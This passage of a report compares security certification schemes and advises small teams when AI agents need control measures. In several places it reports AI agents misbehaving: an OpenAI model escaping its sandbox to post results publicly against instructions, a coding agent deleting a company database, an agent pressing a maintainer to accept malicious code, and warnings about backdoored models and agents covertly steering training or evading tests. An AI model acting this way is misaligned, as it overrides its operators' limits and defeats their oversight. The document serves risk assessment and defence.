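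Small shops get the weakest checks. Card companies generally require an on-site audit only of businesses with more than a million transactions a year, so most shops rely on a scan and a questionnaire they fill in themselves. The longest questionnaire for shops has 340 questions, and a scanner could verify the answers to only 31 of them.

### Delve and LiteLLM

SOC 2 is supposed to be more rigorous because an accounting firm reviews the company's controls. In 2026, the start-up Delve faced accusations that some of these reviews were a sham. Delve used AI agents to gather evidence and help customers get certified in days instead of weeks or months. One of its founders told Inc. in January that it had more than 1,000 customers.

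In March, *Delve*, an anonymous post by DeepDelver (2026), accused the company Delve of inventing evidence and writing conclusions for auditors who approved them without proper checks. It also alleged that Delve told clients they were fully compliant when it had skipped major requirements. According to TechInformed, Delve denied this, saying that it neither conducts audits nor issues fake reports, that independent licensed auditors write the final opinions, and that customers can bring their own auditor. Delve then offered customers free repeat audits and independent security tests.

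Delve's customers included LiteLLM, the AI library that attackers compromised in 2026. LiteLLM's website displayed certifications for SOC 2 and ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and the company had used Delve to obtain them, according to TechCrunch's *Delve did the security compliance on LiteLLM* (2026). On 24 March, two LiteLLM releases containing software that stole credentials were available for about three hours, according to TierZero, a software vendor.

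The attack on LiteLLM is established, but the claims about Delve remain allegations, and neither is evidence for the other. TechCrunch points out that SOC 2 is supposed to cover a company's policies on the outside software it uses, but malware can still get in. LiteLLM might therefore have passed an honest audit and still been attacked. If Delve's reports were fake, every customer that relied on one had false assurance, even if its supplier was never attacked.

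WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* claims that 493 of 494 leaked reports were nearly identical, down to the same typing error. If so, the reports shared a template, which is suspicious but doesn't prove fraud, because auditors can use standard wording for real work. Better evidence would be whether the auditors examined each company's systems and how many companies they failed. WeMoral also reports that Y Combinator, which had backed Delve, cut ties with it and that a class action followed, but neither event shows whether the accusations are true.

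### Basic controls with better evidence

Cyber Essentials has better evidence behind it, though not as much as its supporters claim. It requires five kinds of control: firewalls, secure settings, limits on user accounts, protection against malware, and prompt security updates. The NCSC chose these to counter attackers on the internet who use publicly known tools. It considered many other controls, asking whether each would make a real difference against those attackers and taking into account that every addition would make certification harder and more expensive.

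For the basic Cyber Essentials certificate, an organisation assesses itself and an outside body reviews its answers. A higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds independent testing of the organisation's systems. In the year to February 2024, 31,294 organisations held a certificate, and about a third of them had also reached the higher level. More than five million organisations were eligible, according to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*.

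Pye Tait Consulting cites a 2015 technical evaluation in which the controls mitigated 99% of the vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit from the internet, compared with none without them. This is good evidence that the controls address the intended danger. But the result holds only if a firm has put the controls in place properly, and mitigating 99% of vulnerabilities does not necessarily stop 99% of attacks.

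The scheme's most quoted result is that certified organisations are 92% less likely to make a claim on their cyber insurance. The NCSC attributes this figure to the company that provides the free insurance included with certification. A UK government press release describes the figure as "proving it works".

The figure doesn't prove that certification reduces claims, because careful firms may be more likely to get certified. Suppose half of all firms are careful and make 10 claims per 1,000 firms each year, while the other half are careless and make 90, so the average is 50. If only careful firms got certified, and the certificate changed nothing, certified firms would still make 10 claims per 1,000, which is 80% below the average.

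That matches an earlier official estimate, based on claims from 2022, that certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than uncertified ones with the same policy. Comparing firms with the same policy removes some differences between them, but not differences in how careful they are. The free insurance covers up to £25,000 for organisations with an annual turnover below £20 million that opt in, according to IASME's *Cyber Liability Insurance*. It may also lower the number of claims, because a firm that got its insurance with a certificate might be less likely to remember it after an attack than a firm that bought its own.

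In Pye Tait's survey, 35% of users said they first got certified mainly because government contracts required it. This makes it less likely that the whole difference in claims arises because more cautious firms choose certification. A breakdown of claims by reason for certification would help separate this selection effect from the effect of certification itself, but nobody has published one.

Pye Tait surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never been certified. It did not try to count attacks, because they are infrequent and firms often don't report them. The first group was not a random sample, since many received the survey from the companies that had certified them. Most of this group said the scheme had increased their confidence, and 91% felt better protected against common attacks. But the organisations that had never been certified were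 about as confident in their understanding of security, which suggests that confidence is a poor measure of protection.

The survey also found that users rated their worry about a successful attack at 5.8 out of 10 on average, compared with 3.7 for organisations that had never been certified. This is some evidence against the idea that a certificate makes people complacent. But firms that are already worried may be more likely to seek certification, and the survey didn't measure how worried users were before they were certified.

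*Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Cybersecurity Precautions* (2022), a study of 993 Israeli firms, gives stronger evidence that basic controls work. Many firms improve their security after an attack, so simply comparing firms with and without controls would make the controls look ineffective. To estimate the effect of the controls themselves, the researchers used firms' answers about a cyber security directive, which gave some firms a reason unrelated to past attacks to adopt controls. They found that firms with more controls, such as regular updates and offline backups, were less likely to suffer an incident.

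The method works only if the directive affected incidents solely through the controls. A statistical test supported this assumption but couldn't prove it. The firms also reported their own incidents, and firms with poor security may have missed some. If so, the real benefit would be larger than the estimate.

*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (Woods and Seymour, 2023) reviewed studies of many security measures. Reducing the number of systems an attacker can reach was consistently the most effective, followed by installing security updates quickly. Cyber Essentials requires both to some degree.

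A more demanding certificate doesn't guarantee that basic controls are in place. Among 53 organisations in Pye Tait's survey that had ISO 27001 but not Cyber Essentials, 42% said they met only some of the Cyber Essentials controls. The sample is small, but a customer who wants to know whether a supplier installs security updates should probably ask directly rather than rely on an ISO 27001 certificate.

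### A checklist that worked in some hospitals

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, such as confirming the patient's identity and counting instruments before the team finishes. Haynes and colleagues (2009) tested it in eight hospitals in eight countries, comparing 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced it with 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and the complication rate from 11% to 7%. *Surgical checklists* reports these as reductions of 47% and 36%.

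The hospitals had agreed to take part and received help introducing the checklist. The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement could have come from other changes or from staff knowing that researchers were studying them.

Ontario later pressed all its hospitals to use a surgical checklist and publicly report how often they did so. Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared more than 100,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before they adopted a checklist with a similar number in the three months after. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a relative reduction of 8.5%, which is small enough to be due to chance, as *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital* notes. Complications hardly changed.

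A 47% reduction in deaths would have lowered Ontario's rate to about 0.38%, a change that a study of that size would easily have detected. The checklist may still have had a smaller benefit. Ontario's hospitals also had less room to improve, because their death rate before the checklist was already lower than the rate the first study's hospitals achieved with it.

The hospitals reported using the checklist in almost every operation, but nobody independently checked how well they used it. Lucian Leape, a leading patient safety researcher, argued that the result was disappointing probably because staff weren't really using the checklist. A nurse can tick "instruments counted" without counting them, and the hospital can then truthfully report that it completed the form. This explanation fits the evidence, but it makes it hard to show that the checklist doesn't work, because supporters can always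 blame a failure on poor use.

Results elsewhere are mixed. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes a British study of 965 orthopaedic operations in which deaths and complications both fell slightly, possibly by chance. In an American hospital study of 6,935 operations, wound infections after bowel surgery fell by about half, but deaths did not fall, and infections did not clearly change after any other type of surgery.

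Scotland had more success with a national programme. Deaths after surgery fell by 36.6% in relative terms, according to *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*. The death rate fell much faster while hospitals were introducing the checklist than before, and patients who did not have surgery showed no similar improvement, so a general improvement in hospital care is a less likely explanation. But Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a wider safety strategy, and other parts of that strategy may have contributed.

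### What makes a certificate informative

These schemes differ in what they require, how anyone checks it, and what happens to applicants who fall short.

| Scheme | Does it act on the danger? | Who checks it in place? | Who pays the assessor? | Can an applicant fail? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe's seal | Little, for spam and spyware | Mostly the website itself | The website | Yes, 12% did by TRUSTe's account |
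| Payment-card scan | Yes, if the shop fixes its flaws | A scanner, from outside | The shop | Yes, but six services passed a faulty shop |
| SOC 2 | Partly, through the company's controls | An accounting firm | The company | Yes, in principle |
| Cyber Essentials | Yes, for common internet attacks | A reviewer reads the firm's answers | The firm | Yes |
| Cyber Essentials Plus | Yes, for the same attacks | An independent tester | The firm | Yes |
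| Ontario's surgical checklist | Yes, if staff carry out the steps | Each hospital reports its own use | Nobody | No |

The most important thing about a scheme is whether its measures address the danger. Security updates protect a firm even if no assessor visits, just as the coffee firm's daily refund limit works without a certificate. A team can therefore benefit from following a good checklist even if no one certifies that it did. But an outsider can't tell from a completed checklist whether the team did the work, and so needs an independent test.

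The applicant pays the assessor in every scheme in the table that has one, so changing who pays may be less practical than punishing assessors who are too lenient. The card industry's security council tests scanning companies on its own faulty websites and warns or removes companies that perform badly. It told Rahaman and colleagues that it keeps changing these websites so that scanners can't learn the answers. An insurer has a more direct reason to be strict, because it loses money when it wrongly judges a firm to be safe. But with a £25,000 limit on each policy, it may not investigate very thoroughly.

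A certificate is evidence of safety only if dangerous applicants fail more often than safe ones. A high failure rate doesn't establish this, because an assessor could reject a fifth of applicants for incomplete paperwork and learn little about their safety. Even if dangerous applicants do fail more often, TRUSTe's experience suggests that passing may not show that a system is safe when the certificate attracts many dangerous applicants.

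By these standards, proof that a team has installed a control package is weak evidence that its agent is safe. A screenshot can show that the package is running, but not that it works. The vendor's SOC 2 report wouldn't help much either. It would mainly cover how the vendor runs and protects its own service, and would not normally measure how many of an agent's harmful actions the package stops.

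A more useful certificate would follow Cyber Essentials Plus. It would name the dangers it covers, such as an agent deleting records or sending money to a stranger. An independent tester would then try those actions with the team's own agent on a test account, which takes very little AI expertise.

Such a certificate could cover errors, overreach and common outside attacks. It could not credibly cover scheming, because a scheming model might behave well during the test, and there are no records of past losses from scheming to check the certificate against. Cyber Essentials has a similar exclusion for advanced, targeted attacks. A certificate for AI agents should be just as explicit, or customers may assume that it covers every way an agent could cause harm.

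A certificate for AI control would need to expire sooner than a Cyber Essentials certificate, which lasts a year, because providers update models and founders widen the models' permissions. A test of permissions enforced by software outside the model would remain valid after a model update, as long as the permissions stayed the same, but a test of the model's behaviour might not.

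## Which small teams need more than ordinary security?

A small team needs more than ordinary security if its agent could still cause serious harm before anyone noticed, after the team has limited the agent's access. Few small teams are likely to be in that position, and headcount is a poor guide to which ones are. An agent that drafts newsletters for a 40-person firm could do little harm, while one that works for two maintainers of popular software could send a harmful change to millions of machines.

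IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from a Singaporean government agency, lists factors that make an agent riskier, such as access to sensitive data, freedom to plan its own work and actions that are hard to reverse. Organisation size is not one of them. In one of its case studies, the drug company MSD, which has 75,000 employees, sorts its agents into five levels of agency and gives those at the lowest levels a quick review. Before allowing the highest levels, MSD is adding software that enforces its rules while the agent runs.

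Headcount affects how well a team can respond, but it is a poor guide to how much harm the team's agent could do. A five-person firm has nobody to read alerts at night, which is a reason to give the agent less access.

Measures designed against a hostile model are meant to work even if the agent is looking for a way past them. They include a reviewing model that ignores the agent's explanations, spot checks on work that looks harmless, and tests in which someone plays a hostile agent.

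### What raises the need

Irreversible harm matters most, because a team that discovers it later can't repair it. Dayos, an automation company described in IMDA's guidance, scored each type of internal IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it. Its agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, with only the user's confirmation, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, an engineer must approve the agent's fix. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include changes to live software and permissions.

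This sorting works better for honest mistakes than for hostile acts. Dayos treats password resets and access requests as fully reversible, but if an agent gave an outsider access to an account, nobody could take back what the outsider copied before the next audit. A team worried about a hostile model should therefore consider what harm an action could do before someone reversed it.

One failure can do more damage when a team has access to many other people's systems. An unauthorised version of Cline's software was downloaded about 4,000 times in eight hours, according to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). A three-person firm that manages computers for 60 dental practices poses a similar risk on a smaller scale.

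Long unsupervised runs give an agent more chances to overstep and people fewer chances to notice. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a barrier, but this one often kept trying. In one test, OpenAI had the model work on a contest and told it to post its results only on the company's Slack. The model got past the limits of its isolated environment and posted them on a public website, as the contest rules required. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen the method and used it.

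OpenAI's existing tests had missed this kind of behaviour. The company paused access to the model and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions, because steps that look acceptable individually can together lead to something nobody would approve.

Teams also need more protection when nobody can fully check an agent's output. CSET gives the example of an AI company whose staff could not review the work of thousands of agents writing code and running experiments nonstop. A small team reaches that point with far fewer agents. Output is also easier to check when reviewers have something to compare it with. At the Singaporean bank OCBC, agents draft memos on the source of a customer's wealth, and reviewers can compare each memo with the customer's tax and property documents. A reviewer looking for a deliberately hidden flaw in code has nothing similar to use.

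CSET suggests requiring the agent to write code that people can easily read. It also suggests using a newer model only for the parts of a task that an older, better understood model isn't capable enough to do. A small team could adopt the first idea by rejecting any change its reviewer can't follow.

A team that runs an open-weight model on its own computers loses the provider's monitoring. If it downloads a version modified by a stranger, it also has to trust the stranger's training data. CSET explains that someone can plant examples in training data that make a model behave dangerously only under certain conditions, and researchers have demonstrated this in experiments. The team's own tests might never produce those conditions. But a self-hosted model with no internet connection can't send data to an outsider, so it may be safer than a rented one for some confidential work.

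Even a tiny team has more need of control if it does AI research, because an agent's work can shape later models. CSET warns that an agent could run unauthorised experiments on a company's computers or covertly influence training so that the next model shares its goals. If a three-person lab let an agent choose the training data for a new model, deleting the agent would not remove a fault it had already passed on. A shop that only adjusts a model to match its writing style still mainly risks poor text.

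One of these features alone may not justify much beyond ordinary security. The coffee firm's agent sends emails that can't be unsent, but each goes to one customer about that customer's orders. The need for extra protection is much greater if an agent works overnight on code that nobody fully reads and that thousands of customers then install.

### Three teams compared

For a copywriting agency whose staff paste briefs into a chatbot with no tools connected, the worst credible loss is probably a legal claim over a false statement that the editor missed. The agency first needs someone to check facts and a rule about which client information staff may enter. A control package could remove personal data from the briefs before the provider receives them. It would add almost no protection against a hostile model, which could do harm only through text that an editor reads. If nobody at the agency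 can check a certain kind of claim, such as how a medicine works, the agency should stop using the model for that work.

An eight-person software firm whose coding agent can change the live product has more to lose. At PocketOS, a coding agent deleted the company's database in nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. No person could have responded to an alert in time. But PocketOS eventually got its data back, so deletion may not be the worst credible loss. If an agent added code that secretly sent customers' records to an outsider, the firm could never undo the leak.

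The firm should start with backups the agent can't reach, a test copy without live keys, and a person who releases each change. It should also find out what its suppliers allow. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that PocketOS's hosting company let a single request erase the live data and the backups without asking for confirmation.

A package would then add a check on each command before it runs and a second review of each proposed change, which is useful when the human reviewer is skimming. A package that relies on spotting unusual behaviour may take a while to work well. Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend collecting at least 30 days of an agent's normal activity before tuning the alerts, and Help Net Security points out that the riskiest agents are running during that month. The firm could keep its agent on the test copy during that time.

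The firm should narrow the agent's task for code that controls logins, payments or access to customer data. The agent could explain that code and write tests for it, while a person makes the changes.

Of the three teams, the six volunteers who maintain code installed on millions of machines have the strongest case for control, even if their project earns nothing. In March 2026 an attacker took over the account of the main maintainer of axios, a software library, and published two harmful versions that were available for about three hours. Datadog Security Labs reports that axios has more than 100 million downloads a week and that 174,000 other packages depend on it. That rate works out to about 1.8 million downloads in three hours, though many would have been of older, safe versions, and one machine can account for several.

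The attacker was human and used impersonation and a fake Slack workspace to gain access to the maintainer's computer, according to the maintainer's account quoted in *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026). The volunteers should therefore begin by requiring two people to approve each release from separate accounts. They should also keep the credentials for publishing away from the agent and from any bot that reads public bug reports.

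A package could add a model from a different developer to review every change for hidden harm. The maintainers could test this reviewer by planting flawed code in a private copy of the project. The reviewer could also protect them from other people's agents. The AISI incident, in which an agent pressed a maintainer to accept malicious code, shows that a project can face a deceptive agent without using AI itself.

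If the volunteers have no time to read what the reviewing model flags, they should limit their agent to drafting documentation and sorting bug reports, with no way to publish anything.

Some invented figures show how much the three teams differ. Suppose a failure that gets past the ordinary measures would cost the agency $5,000 and the software firm $200,000. A harmful release by the volunteers would cost $200 to clean up on each of 100,000 machines, or $20 million. Suppose also that each team has a 0.1% chance a year that a hidden fault in its model causes that loss.

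| Team | Loss if a failure gets through | Expected yearly loss from a hidden fault | Yearly value of halving that risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copywriting agency | $5,000 | $5 | $2.50 |
| Software firm | $200,000 | $200 | $100 |
| Volunteer maintainers | $20 million, mostly borne by users | $20,000 | $10,000 |

For the software firm, protection against the hidden fault is worth at most $100 a year. If the package also halved a 2% yearly chance of an equally costly error or outside attack, it would be worth another $2,000 a year. The firm could sensibly buy a package, but mainly to prevent those errors and attacks rather than scheming.

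In the volunteers' case, halving the risk is worth $10,000 a year, but almost all of that benefit goes to their users. Expecting six unpaid people to cover the cost is unrealistic. The companies that depend on their code have a better reason to pay for the reviewing.

### When to look again

Models are gaining autonomy quickly, so a team that is low-risk today may not stay that way. OpenAI, for example, saw a barrier that was enough for earlier models fail once a model kept trying. A team's tools change too. The copywriting agency's software supplier might add a feature that publishes drafts directly to clients' websites, and one employee could turn it on.

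The pace of change is a good reason to reassess the risk often, but a weaker reason to install control before a team needs it. A package would need testing again on each new model, and CSET warns that current control methods might fail against agents that are much better at hacking and planning. Teams that don't yet need control would do better to start recording their agent's normal activity early, since those records take time to build up, and to keep a current list of the agent's permissions.

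A team should reassess its security needs when it changes the model, gives the agent new permissions or lets it run longer without supervision. IMDA similarly recommends a light review for small changes, such as rewording a prompt, and says a new model or more autonomy may need a full review.

After any change of model, including one the provider makes, the team should repeat its tests and record the model version with each result.

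A new permission can be dangerous in combination with those an agent already has. For example, an agent that reads customer records could leak them if the team later lets it send email to confirm appointments.

Longer runs increase the risk that an agent will overstep, even if the hourly risk stays the same. An agent with a 0.1% chance of overstepping each hour has about a 0.8% chance of doing so at least once in eight hours, and nearly a 4% chance in 40. The real increase may be steeper, because OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs. It has since trained the long-running model to remember them better.

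Exposure can also grow even if the agent stays the same. A library with 1,000 users may have a million two years later, and a harmful release would then reach far more people.

Another review needn't take long. The team can work out the largest loss its agent could now cause, have the agent attempt a few forbidden but harmless actions on a test account, and decide whether the agent's limits are still sufficient. It may need to reduce the agent's freedom. Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommends increasing autonomy in stages and withdrawing it after failures.

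GovTech, which builds digital services for Singapore's government, introduced coding agents in stages. It first gave them only to its own staff, for use on low-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. It built central logging and tested its safeguards during that phase, then began extending access to other agencies. A small team could similarly start with one person and one unimportant project.

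### What a team can honestly claim

A team that has installed a package can claim very little until it tests the package on its own agent. An honest description of the package includes which actions it checks, which threats it was tested against, on whose system and when, and what it doesn't cover.

The software firm might be tempted to write this on its website:

> Industry-leading AI control protects our coding agent, so your data is safe.

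Customers can't check "industry-leading", and "safe" covers threats that nobody tested. After a suitable test, the firm could write this instead:

> Our control package checks every command our coding agent runs and every code change it proposes. On 2 November 2026 we tested it on a copy of our product, using our current model version. We staged 40 attempts to delete records, copy customer data or read stored passwords. In half of them, the agent was following instructions hidden in a file. The package stopped 34 of the 40. It does not check what the agent does through outside services or judge the quality of the code. We have not tested it against a model that is trying to evade it. A person approves every release. We will repeat the test if we change the model, the agent's permissions or how long it runs unsupervised.

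The statement gives the number of misses but doesn't describe how they happened, because that could help an attacker.

Stopping 34 of 40 attempts is a catch rate of 85%, but with so few attempts, the true rate for similar ones could plausibly be from about 71% to 93%. Even stopping all 40 would be consistent with missing about 7% of similar attempts. The firm also chose the attempts itself, and real ones may be harder to stop. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that small changes in wording can affect the results of such tests, and that the tests only partly reflect real use.

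A narrow test can still support a useful claim. IMDA's guidance describes a test for City Developments Limited, a Singaporean property company that wanted to know whether its internal AI system would show employees data they had no right to see. The consultancy Knovel Engineering logged in to seven accounts with different permissions, asked indirect questions about four areas of the business, and compared the answers with those given to authorised users. Such a test supports a claim about data access in that system on that date, but it can't show whether the system would delete something. A small team could run a simpler version with two test accounts in an afternoon.

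A team that hasn't run any tests can still describe the package accurately. It could write: "We installed this package in November 2026. The vendor reports that it stopped 90% of attempts in the vendor's own test. We have not tested it on our agent."

The firm may lose some sales by being honest about its results, because a customer comparing two suppliers might see six misses out of 40 as a weakness and choose the supplier that promises safety. Customers can reduce this problem by asking every supplier what it tested, when, on whose system, and how many attempts got through.
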